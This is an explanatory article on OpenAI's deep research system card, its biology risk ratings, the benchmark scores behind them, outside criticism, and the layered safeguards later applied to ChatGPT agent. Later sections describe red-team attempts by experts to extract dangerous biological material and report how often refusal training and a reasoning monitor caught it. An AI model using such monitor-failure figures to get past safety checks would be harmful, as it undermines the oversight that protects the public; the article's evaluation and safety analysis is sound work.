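# OpenAI's deep research system card and its warning about biological weapons

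## What OpenAI published in February 2025 and how it was reported

Deep research is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that answers a user's question by searching the web and writing a long report with citations, which takes five to thirty minutes. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 and published a safety report on it, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on 25 February. The company rated the risk as "medium" in every category it tracked, including biology. It also warned that its models were close to giving novices real help in creating known biological threats, meaning harmful agents that already exist or have been described. Some critics have since argued that OpenAI had not ruled out a higher rating, while others argue that its tests could not show real danger.

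### The product and its system card

Deep research runs on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released as a separate product in February 2025. o3 is a reasoning model, a type of language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI trained the model on browsing tasks and used another model to grade its answers. It learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run short programs. In its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 had scored 9.1%, but unlike deep research, it did not have web access.

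A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes on the safety testing of a model or product. OpenAI treats these cards as part of its voluntary promises to governments. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI wrote for the Paris AI summit that February, lists the cards it had already issued, including those for GPT-4o, o1 and the web-using agent Operator. OpenAI's staff choose the tests, run most of them and write up the results, but for deep research, outside specialists also supplied some of the questions and probed the model.

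The deep research system card is 35 pages long. About the first ten pages cover everyday risks such as privacy, biased answers, invented facts and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Most of the rest reports tests for catastrophic risks, to which OpenAI applied a policy it had written fourteen months earlier.

### The 2023 Preparedness Framework

That policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI meant it for risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human help. A model receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical in each category. OpenAI called its thresholds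 "speculative" and expected to revise them.

Each model gets two scores per category. The pre-mitigation score describes what the model can do without safety measures, and the post-mitigation score describes what it can still do with them in place. OpenAI may deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score is medium or below, and may continue developing it only if that score is high or below. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore reach the public if safeguards lowered its score to medium.

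If OpenAI expects a model's pre-mitigation score to reach high, the framework commits the company to harden its security against theft of the model by the time the model reaches that level. The deep research system card, published in February 2025, contains such a forecast.

For chemical and biological risk, the boundary between medium and high depends on who benefits. OpenAI defined medium as "meaningfully improved assistance that increases ability for existing experts" in the relevant advanced fields "to be able to create a known CBRN threat". Its examples were tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down), information about suppliers and plans for distribution. OpenAI considered the risk at this level limited, reasoning that experts already have the expertise and a reputation.

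A model is rated High if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector". The second is that it gives "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" meaningfully improved assistance, so that they can create a CBRN threat. OpenAI gives an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training. The company wrote that such help would be "a major increase in accessibility, which requires drastic action", especially in biology and chemistry, where the materials are easier to obtain.

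These definitions do not use the word "novice", which is central to much of the later dispute. The card uses it to mean a person with basic training. People with no training come under the critical level, which a model reaches if it enables "anyone" to create a known threat. The novice in the 2025 warning is therefore closer to a first-year biology student than to a random member of the public.

OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the tests and sets "indicators", scores that point towards a given risk level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, reviews the results and, according to the system card, determines the level in each category. Under the framework's 2023 text, the group only advised. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision and could act without the group, and the board could reverse leadership's decisions. All of these people work for or govern the company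 whose product they are judging, but the framework also provided for audits by independent third parties, at intervals set by the group or when leadership or the board asked for one.

Anyone who looks up the card today can easily mistake which standard it used. OpenAI keeps a copy on its Deployment Safety Hub, and the first table in that copy gives thresholds for three categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These come from the revised framework of April 2025, and OpenAI described its card for o3 and o4-mini as the first under that version. In the original PDF, the corresponding table lists everyday hazards and the measures against them, and the ratings throughout use the four categories of 2023.

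### The ratings and the warning

The Safety Advisory Group classified deep research as medium risk overall and in each of the four categories. It was the first OpenAI model rated medium in cybersecurity. Within CBRN, the group was concerned about chemistry and biology, which OpenAI identified as the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. The company believed the model could not meaningfully assist with radiological or nuclear weapons, but noted that it had tested this without access to classified information.

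The biology section opens by basing the rating on OpenAI's finding that the model could help experts with the operational planning needed to recreate a known biological threat. This closely matches the framework's definition of medium because it involves experts and a known threat.

OpenAI warned in the system card that several of its biology evaluations indicate "our models are on the cusp of being able to meaningfully ...", which would put them over its high threshold. The company expected capabilities to keep rising fast and "models to cross this threshold in the near future".

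The rating applies to deep research, while the warning is about "our models". OpenAI had compared deep research with GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini on much of the same biology material, and it presented its conclusion as one about where its models as a whole were heading. So it is inaccurate to report that OpenAI thought deep research in particular was about to help novices build weapons, although deep research was the newest model in the comparison and usually scored at or near the top. OpenAI did not say when a model would cross the threshold or which model it would be. It also did not specify whether "our models" meant the research versions without the final safety training (pre-mitigation models) or the versions that users get (post-mitigation models). The two behaved very differently on the most sensitive questions.

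What OpenAI promised to do about it falls into two parts. A general list of safeguards covers all four categories, and several items on it bear on biology:

- filtering harmful material out of the training data, including content that could help someone make CBRN weapons, and using a filter on inputs;
- "deliberative alignment", a training method that teaches a model to reason about OpenAI's safety policies before it answers;
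- monitoring of use for signs of CBRN misuse;
- better automated classifiers to detect violations of its usage policies, and more investment in information security.

In the biology section, OpenAI also said it was "intensifying" its investment in safeguards and developing harder tests that were closer to real-world risk. It gave no deadlines or spending figures for either.

In the last item, OpenAI encouraged "broader efforts" by others to prepare for a world in which the informational barriers to creating such threats are "drastically lower", such as stronger physical security for materials that could contribute to them. It did not name a government or an industry that should act. Controlling materials works wherever an attacker gets information, while safeguards inside ChatGPT can restrain only the people who use it. The passage suggests that OpenAI did not expect information to remain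 the obstacle for long.

### Three weeks without a card

Deep research was on sale for 23 days before OpenAI published the system card containing the biology warning. OpenAI opened the feature on 2 February to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month and could make up to 100 queries. In the launch post, it promised "even more rigorous testing" and a release to the $20 Plus tier in about a month if the safety checks went well. A day later it added a note that it had tested the underlying early version of o3, found it to be medium risk, and would publish a system card when Plus users got access. It extended the feature to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area on 5 February. OpenAI published the card on 25 February, the day it gave Plus subscribers access.

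Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected almost at once. He wrote that he was sad there was no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming" (the practice of having people attack a model to find its weaknesses). He pointed out that o3-mini, a smaller model, was already "getting into potentially dangerous territory on some capabilities". He also found the promise of further testing vague, because it could mean that OpenAI had run automated tests but no red teaming yet, or that it would withdraw the product if later tests pointed to a high rating. He agreed that releasing in stages had value, but denied that this meant "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

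The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these remarks in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) and added his own criticism. OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini only two days before it launched a product built on the full o3, and he considered the omission "strongly against the spirit" of the commitments that AI companies had made at the White House and in Seoul. When he asked OpenAI for an explanation, he received the same text as the note of 3 February. As he understood the company's position, it runs safety tests before even a limited release. However, a release to Pro users alone does not oblige it to publish the results, which it must do only once a model reaches Plus users, free users or developers who build on it.

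Mowshowitz replied that anyone with $200 could become a Pro user, which made the release "not that limited" where the gravest misuse is concerned. This is a fair point, because a price of $200 a month limits the number of users, which helps against mass-produced scams or propaganda, but does little to stop one determined person, which is the worry in biology. However, OpenAI said in the card that the tests and governance reviews had preceded the Pro launch, and Mowshowitz himself thought the product was probably safe. The dispute was over disclosure. The 3 February note gave the public the medium rating without the warning that qualified it, and OpenAI has not made clear when it reached the judgment behind that warning.

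Saahil Gupta made the same complaint in a Change.org petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, which had little effect. Gupta asked why the documentation should wait when the product was already in use. The petition's page shows 15 supporters and is marked as a victory. The petition lists five risks, including misinformation, cyberattacks and mass persuasion, but not biological weapons.

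### The press coverage

When the card appeared, most reporters were writing about deep research becoming available on a cheaper subscription. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users* (2025) listed the card among several improvements, such as embedded images, and gave the medium rating without mentioning biology. Neowin's *OpenAI expands Deep research feature to all ChatGPT paid plan users* likewise reported the card and the rating, and Business Today (2025) noted that a card had come out. AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research* (2025) did not mention the card. It warned about invented facts, citing a law firm that had filed eight fictitious court cases.

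TechCrunch, a technology news site, discussed the card but led with persuasion and developers' access, and OpenAI then corrected the card's wording. In the current persuasion section, OpenAI calls deep research ill-suited to mass campaigns because it is slow, needs a lot of computing power and has low usage limits. OpenAI also says there that it is reconsidering how it assesses persuasion in the real world, but does not link that work to developers' access.

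Few writers quoted the biology sentence in February and March 2025. The clearest quotation is in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), published the day the card came out. Most of the post is about the tool's tendency to leave out crucial facts while sounding authoritative. At the end he quoted the warning, which he called "slightly unsettling", ending the quotation just before the passage on physical security.

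The way OpenAI presented the warning probably explains much of this silence. The warning is on page 17 of the PDF. OpenAI's web page introducing the card showed a scorecard with four medium ratings and left out the warning, so a reporter on a deadline would have seen only the medium ratings.

In June 2025 OpenAI repeated much the same warning it had given in February on page 17 of the system card, and this time it made headlines. The company published a blog post on biological risk and its executives spoke to reporters. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach the high level. Fortune (2025) covered the story the next day and explained the company's fear of "novice uplift", where uplift means how much more people can do with a model than with other resources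 such as the internet alone.

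## OpenAI's case for a medium rating and a warning

OpenAI based the medium rating and the warning about novices on six written tests and two rounds of expert review. Four of the tests had human scores for comparison. Deep research beat the typical human score on three of them and fell well short on the fourth, which involved correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures.

### Two versions of the model

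OpenAI tested both the pre-mitigation (research) model and the post-mitigation (released) model, with and without web browsing. Testing both versions matters because a model that scores zero may either not know the answer or refuse to give it.

A low score after mitigation did not by itself lower a model's rating. In its *o3-mini System Card*, published on 31 January 2025, OpenAI explained that it had given both versions of o3-mini the same risk levels "to err on the side of caution". Deep research likewise kept its medium rating with the safeguards in place, even though the released model refused the most openly dangerous questions.

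### The six tests

The table gives the best score that any version of deep research achieved on each test.

| Test | Format and origin | Deep research | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Long written answers; Gryphon Scientific with OpenAI | Above 20% at each of five stages | No score given |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions; SecureBio | 62% | 40% (average) |
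| BioLP-Bench | 800 short-answer questions; published benchmark | Above 38.4% | 38.4% (expert average) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions; FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 28% | 42% (expert median), 54% (expert consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice; Gryphon Scientific with OpenAI | 72% | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) |
| WMDP Biology | 1,520 multiple-choice questions; published benchmark | 90% | No score given |

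The long-form questions cover the most ground. They follow the five stages of creating a biological threat set out in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024): ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI write the questions and detailed marking schemes. OpenAI's o1-preview model graded the answers, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement.

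Without browsing, the pre-mitigation model scored above 20% at every stage. The post-mitigation model scored 0% on all the physical steps because it refused to answer. OpenAI seems to have used 20% as a marker, although the figure looks low. In the o3-mini card, it reported that o3-mini had reached either 20% or twice GPT-4o's pass rate at each of the four stages after ideation, but it did not say which risk level that marker stood for. The ideation score was the newer result, since every model had done poorly at that stage in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published in December.

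OpenAI noted that this test was close to saturation, the point at which it no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. Later results support this. When OpenAI ran the same questions that August for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three competitors' models also seemed able to pull together information on all five stages.

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and combine text with images. They test whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. With browsing, the pre-mitigation model scored 62% and the post-mitigation model 55%. OpenAI said at the time only that every model had beaten the average human score. Two months later, its *o3 and o4-mini system card* gave that average as 40%. GPT-4o had also beaten the average, scoring roughly 41%. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low risk in biology, so beating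 the average human score was not enough for a medium rating.

Two other tests on faulty laboratory procedures gave opposite results. BioLP-Bench has 800 short-answer questions drawn from only 11 procedures. Experts averaged 38.4%. In December, o1 scored 33% to 34%, but o3-mini and all later models did better than the experts.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended is based on a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. Each question presents a published procedure with a serious error added and describes the failed result, and the test-taker must propose a fix. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 questions, so the model had to write its own answers. OpenAI also gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score, which pools the group's answers, was 54%. The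 post-mitigation model scored 28% with browsing and 27% without.

Removing the multiple-choice options made a large difference. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, o1-preview scored 81% with the options, about the same as human experts who could use Google. The open version is closer to real work, since a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't have a short list of possible causes to choose from. OpenAI considered it more diverse and better verified than BioLP-Bench, which is a reason to give it more weight where the two disagree. It has also stayed useful for longer, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a safety report from June 2026, still lists it among the company's biology tests.

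For the tacit knowledge test, Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI chose some questions that a person could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and others that only someone who had tried the procedure could answer. Deep research scored 68% and 72%, slightly outperforming every earlier model. Both scores are above the 80th percentile for PhD experts, which is 63%, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.

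OpenAI contradicted itself on whether browsing raised the score. It gave the results "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, which would mean browsing lowered the score, but a few lines later it reported a 4% gain from browsing. It probably listed the two numbers in the wrong order, since browsing also raised o3's score on this test by 7 points in April. The order doesn't affect the comparison with the experts.

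This test also shows that a single score is weak evidence of a model's risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o had already scored 69% on a tacit knowledge and troubleshooting set, with its answers pooled over ten attempts. Pooling usually raises a score, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated low risk, scored within a few points of a model that OpenAI described as close to high risk.

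The last test, WMDP Biology, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a published benchmark on hazardous knowledge. Deep research scored 90% with browsing, while o1 and o3-mini scored 86%. This is the model's highest score and probably the least informative, because earlier models had left little room for improvement and the questions are public.

### What the experts judged

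OpenAI also had biosecurity experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, try to get the pre-mitigation model to help design new biological threats. None of their 31 scenarios reached the high or critical level. In the same exercise with o1 a few months earlier, they had rated 22 of 34 scenarios medium and 12 low.

The experts found o1 good at collecting biological knowledge, but thought deep research went a step further because it could connect separate sources and apply the ideas in a new way. It still could not produce answers that were both novel and technically feasible. One of the two routes to a high rating is helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, so this is the card's most direct evidence on either route.

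The other route concerns people with basic training, and here OpenAI relied on a second group of experts. They had access to both versions of the model, saw the test results, and concluded that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. OpenAI acknowledged that these experts had made only limited use of the model. Their wording also leaves open that a novice might get substantial help without being fully enabled, and that a talented novice might get further than an average one.

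### How far the scores can be trusted

OpenAI listed several reasons for caution, which do not all support the same conclusion. One is contamination, which can make a model look more capable than it is. A model that browses the web may find the answers to a published test, or a discussion that gives hints, and get a high score without solving the problem. Keeping the test out of the training data, the usual precaution, does not prevent this.

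The clearest example of how browsing can inflate scores is OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, in which the model solves hacking puzzles by finding a hidden piece of text. OpenAI found many attempts in which the model had come across a published solution. When OpenAI excluded those attempts, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on college-level puzzles and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones, and browsing no longer gave a measurable advantage.

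For biology, OpenAI used a simpler check and compared scores with and without browsing. Browsing raised the post-mitigation model's score by 2 points on BioLP-Bench, 3 on WMDP Biology and 1 on ProtocolQA. These gains are small, and the score also rose by 4 points on the tacit knowledge test, whose questions had never been published, so the model probably wasn't looking up many answers. However, the check cannot detect answers memorised in training, because the model would know those without browsing too. OpenAI classed BioLP-Bench and WMDP Biology as contaminated, partly because both are public, and left them out of the main biology tests for o3 and o4-mini. Outside researchers have tried to reduce memorisation by including some unpublished procedures from experts in the new version of ProtocolQA in *LABBench2* (2026).

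The virology and tacit knowledge tests do not have this problem because their questions were not online, so they are the strongest evidence that the model was capable. Contamination could only have raised the model's score on ProtocolQA, which makes that result the best evidence of its limits.

By contrast, OpenAI's second caveat was that all its results were lower bounds, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might bring out abilities that its testers had missed. The ProtocolQA results give this some support. The pre-mitigation model is supposed to represent the worst case, yet the post-mitigation model scored higher. The same had happened with o3-mini, whose research version scored 18% and whose released version scored 23%. If safety training was not holding the research versions back, they should have done at least as well as the later versions,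 so OpenAI had probably not got the best possible performance out of them. By April, a research version of o3 with browsing had passed the experts' median of 42%.

The third caveat, which OpenAI acknowledged, is that its 95% confidence intervals can be too narrow, especially for small tests. OpenAI calculated them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each question. This captures how much the model's answers vary between attempts, but not the chance that another, equally reasonable set of questions would have been easier or harder.

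If the 108 ProtocolQA questions are a random sample of possible questions, a score of 28% has a margin of error of up to about 8 points either way. The model's 14-point gap below the median expert is larger than that, although the human score is also uncertain because it comes from only 19 scientists. The 5-point improvement on o3-mini is within the margin. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the margin suggests because both answered the same questions, but the evidence that deep research did worse than the experts is still stronger than the evidence that it did better than o3-mini.

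### From the scores to "medium, but close"

The medium rating has good support. Under OpenAI's definition, a model rates medium if it can help experts with a known threat, and OpenAI had already watched experts use similar models. Six biologists had worked with o1 for a week, and seven with the research version of o3-mini. All of them found that the models helped significantly beyond what the internet offered, although both models sometimes invented details. OpenAI also had 46 experts compare answers from the research version of o1 with some of the best answers human experts had written using the internet. They preferred the model's answer for accuracy 75% of the time. OpenAI did not report repeating these exercises with deep research, but deep research did at least as well as o1 on most of the tests given to both.

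Several results suggest a rating above medium. The pre-mitigation model could gather information on every stage of threat creation. It beat most individual experts on knowledge that normally comes from experience, and it beat the average expert on BioLP-Bench. Signature Science's experts saw a real improvement in its reasoning. A novice such as a first-year biology student lacks the knowledge that these tests cover. If a model can supply what most specialists would know, it removes one of the student's main obstacles.

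Other results count against a high rating. The model could correct little more than a quarter of the faulty procedures in ProtocolQA, and novices are the least able to notice when its advice is wrong. Experts can discard its bad suggestions, so an unreliable assistant may still help them while leaving a novice stuck. The experts who assessed the model also found no scenario that reached high, and they did not think the average novice would be fully enabled. On this reading, the medium rating and the warning are consistent.

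The argument for speaking early rests on the harm that delay could cause. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI noted that many safeguards take time to put in place and promised to forecast risks for that reason. In its 2024 study, it added that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It applied the same thinking in June 2025 in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, where it rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

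In the o3-mini card, published 25 days before the deep research card, OpenAI wrote that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because they could not yet replace hands-on laboratory skills. The deep research card has the warning in place of that sentence. Yet between the two cards the best virology score rose only from 59% to 62%, the best ProtocolQA score from 23% to 28%, and the tacit knowledge score from 68% to 72%. The larger jump had come earlier, between GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. OpenAI appears to have changed its view because of the overall trend and the experts' impressions, rather than because any one result passed a threshold.

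OpenAI had not published such a threshold. Its 2023 framework defines high risk in words rather than by scores on biology tests. OpenAI had explained the difficulty in a 2024 study, writing that it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous. That study used an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, but the score applied to people's answers, and the deep research tests had no equivalent.

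None of the six tests involved a novice, either. In each, the model answered questions by itself, and OpenAI had to estimate how much those answers would help somebody with little training. An illustrative scorecard in the 2023 framework describes a more direct test, in which biology students work with a search engine, either with or without a GPT model. OpenAI had run a study of this kind with GPT-4 that included 50 student-level participants, and had tested GPT-4o with both novices and experts.

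The tests also involved no physical laboratory work. In January, OpenAI had cited the need for hands-on skill as its reason for ruling out help to non-experts, but it reported no new measurement of that skill in February. The scores therefore did not show how much of a model's knowledge a novice could use or how much of the remaining difficulty lay in the laboratory, and the Safety Advisory Group had to judge both.

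## The criticism that OpenAI had not ruled out high risk

OpenAI had no direct measurement of what a novice could do with its models, so the rating depended on how the company treated the missing evidence. In February 2025 it rated deep research medium because it had no proof that the model reached the high threshold. Some critics think a developer should instead have to show that a model is below that threshold before releasing it as medium. A high rating, unlike a medium one, would have obliged OpenAI to reduce the risk before release.

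### What a test must do to rule out a danger

Luca Righetti, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2024 that OpenAI had not ruled out high risk for o1-preview, its first model with a medium rating for CBRN risk. OpenAI maintained that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices create a biological threat, because doing so takes laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The company was developing a hands-on laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but it released o1-preview before that work was finished and cited three multiple-choice tests instead.

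Righetti reasoned that a test of this kind can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. A model that cannot answer fairly easy questions about laboratory work is unlikely to coach a beginner through it. If a model passes an easy test or fails a very hard one, it could still be above or below the high-risk threshold.

None of the three tests met both conditions. ProtocolQA, in its original multiple-choice form, was probably easier than coaching a novice, but o1-preview did about as well as experts with internet access. On a test of planning DNA experiments, o1-preview scored 39%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for random guessing. But FutureHouse had designed that test around professional research, and experts needed special software and up to an hour per question, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner.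 On the tacit knowledge test, o1-preview scored about 69%, but OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

Righetti also objected that OpenAI had tested the model by itself, without a person using it. In an earlier OpenAI exercise with long-form biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. Yet OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o by itself scored close to zero. He cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking. If the results are comparable, a model's own score can greatly understate what a person can do with its help.

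He concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether o1-preview met the definition of high risk, and that OpenAI might not know either. He did not claim that the model was dangerous, and he credited OpenAI with publishing enough for others to check its reasoning, which most of its competitors had not done.

### What the deep research tests added

By February 2025 OpenAI had dealt with part of this criticism. It had removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, given the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs, and published expert scores for the tacit knowledge test.

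The new ProtocolQA result came closest to meeting Righetti's two conditions. Deep research scored well below the median expert, and the test is fairly easy in one respect, because it uses commonly published procedures with what OpenAI calls "egregious errors" added. A model that misses those would probably miss many of the subtler mistakes a beginner makes.

The result still does not settle the matter, because the test scores a single answer, while a novice can try a suggestion, describe what happened and ask again. Deep research also beat the human average on BioLP-Bench, which is meant to measure much the same skill. That comparison deserves less weight than it seems to, since the benchmark's creator has said that he used graduate students as his experts because he could not afford more senior ones. On the tacit knowledge test, deep research outscored most individual specialists, so that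 test could not rule out high risk either.

OpenAI had not yet reported a hands-on test. Four months later, in its June 2025 post on biology, OpenAI said the research it was investing in still included laboratory studies of novices doing harmless stand-in tasks.

### A one-in-three chance

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the same criticism of several companies' models in mid-2025. He put the chance that o3 exceeded OpenAI's high threshold at perhaps 35%, assuming testers had drawn out its full abilities. He thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 might also exceed the equivalent thresholds in their developers' policies. All three had outperformed expert virologists on a demanding test of practical virology, and he knew of no public test that ruled out the danger.

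The figure is one person's estimate, and Greenblatt acknowledged that he was not an expert in some of the relevant fields and that much of his understanding was second-hand. The figure also implies that o3 was probably below the threshold. He complained that companies had released models despite a substantial chance of being wrong, without saying how large they thought that chance was. He wanted them to state their uncertainty, preferably in numbers, and to let outside experts with no stake in the outcome examine the tests and publish their own view.

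Two readers objected to Greenblatt's argument. One thought the main problem was that the tests were too weak to support the companies' claims, even if those claims were true. Another worried that announcing that a model might be useful for weapons would encourage people to try using it that way. The second objection is a reason to show the details to an auditor privately, which would meet most of Greenblatt's demand.

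The most direct evidence would come from a trial that compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a comparison of seven developers and found that only Anthropic had run such a trial. Anthropic had hired participants through two outside firms and given groups of eight to ten of them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

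The institute's entry for OpenAI was "None". This presumably refers to recent models, because OpenAI had run human studies with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic was the one company with a trial, but that trial was small and tested planning, not whether novices could do the laboratory work.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI had presented its tests only as indicators for its Safety Advisory Group to weigh, never as proof. It wrote in June 2025 that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. For deep research, it could also cite its expert reviewers' doubts about novices.

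OpenAI also responded that it was strengthening safeguards before it needed them. If they worked, a mistaken rating would matter less. By June it had put early versions of its planned protections on several models that it still considered below high, including o3. The protections included monitoring for suspicious biological requests, with human review where necessary.

This is a reasonable defence of releasing deep research, but a weaker defence of its risk rating. OpenAI could hardly have completed a laboratory trial for every new model when it was releasing them every few months. But it could still choose which way to err when it couldn't finish the decisive test in time. In February it chose the lower rating and added a warning, whereas in July it chose the higher rating.

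### The threshold and the forecast

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium levels and kept high and critical, so it then had to decide whether each model had reached high. In biology, high now covers only meaningful help to novices with basic training. In 2023, a model could also be rated high for helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, but that now counts as critical.

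The revision therefore removed the high-risk criterion for which OpenAI had the most direct expert evidence. A high rating now depended entirely on how much a model could help novices, and OpenAI had not tested novices with these models. It rated o3 below high that month.

On 18 June OpenAI forecast that upcoming models would reach its high risk tier. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that the worry was people copying things that experts already know well, and that novel threats were not yet within reach. Some coverage overstated the forecast. Fortune wrote of people with "no scientific background", although the definition assumes basic training, and described high as the company's top risk tier, although critical is higher.

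### ChatGPT agent and the burden of proof

On 17 July 2025, nearly five months after the deep research card, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator's ability to use the web. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the product as high risk in biology and chemistry. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

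OpenAI's own tests showed little sign of a jump in capability. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions and scored below the experts' consensus on tacit knowledge. It had the best score so far on ProtocolQA but was still below the median expert. In April, a research version of o3 had scored 43% on that test, just above the median expert, but o3 also fell below the median after OpenAI did further work to remove contamination.

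Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of deep research that did not refuse requests. They judged that it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. Undergraduates with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The specialists considered a resourceful, persistent novice the real threat. In an outside review, SecureBio saw some new abilities, mostly on tasks that required finding and combining many sources.

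The experts' view on novices was similar to that of another group in February, which had doubted that an average novice would be fully enabled. OpenAI reached the opposite decision in July because it applied the high safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous, whereas in February the lack of such proof had led to a lower rating. This is close to what Righetti's standard would require, although OpenAI did not promise to apply the same rule to every future model.

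OpenAI attributed the change to an accumulation of small gains. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp", and later improvements that might each look minor could together push a model over the threshold. This is a sound argument against judging each model only by comparison with the last one, since a developer who did so could cross the threshold without noticing. But if ChatGPT agent was only slightly more capable than o3, and OpenAI could not rule out high risk for it, the case for ruling out high risk for o3 three months earlier cannot have been strong.

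OpenAI's safeguards may help explain the timing. The company had spent months trying out new protections on models such as o3, so a high rating was easier to adopt in July than it would have been in February. Building the protections first was sensible, but if a company gives the higher rating only once it can meet the conditions attached, the date of the rating is weak evidence of when the danger arose.

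### The safeguards that followed

The high rating required OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on biological work that could be used for good or harm. Two automated systems checked all the product's traffic. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, classified answers as safe or unsafe to show.

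OpenAI added human review and bans for suspicious accounts and, in extreme cases, reports to the police. It also offered rewards to selected researchers who found general ways past the protections, and planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists. The company expected an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to notice.

The first results showed why OpenAI wanted several layers. When experienced testers with relevant PhDs tried to extract dangerous material, the model, relying on its training alone, responded safely 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content. These figures don't describe ordinary use, but they are far from the "near perfection" that Heidecke had told Axios was necessary. Multiplying the failure rates would not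 reliably estimate the protection from all layers together, because a request that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past another.

Nikki Teran assessed the release for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. She praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. She thought the real test would be how the system performed in use, and asked how well it would resist attempts to get around it, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it would detect an attacker.

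News coverage was less careful to distinguish a precaution from a finding. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* that the rating meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance, though she reported the lack of definitive evidence further down. She also quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called the risk "very real" while admitting that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model would enable a novice. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) gave designing a virus as an example of what a novice might do, but the high threshold concerns known threats. It also quoted the publication Transformer's observation that the public was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to apply safeguards.

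### Ratings since then

OpenAI kept the protections for later models. Its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

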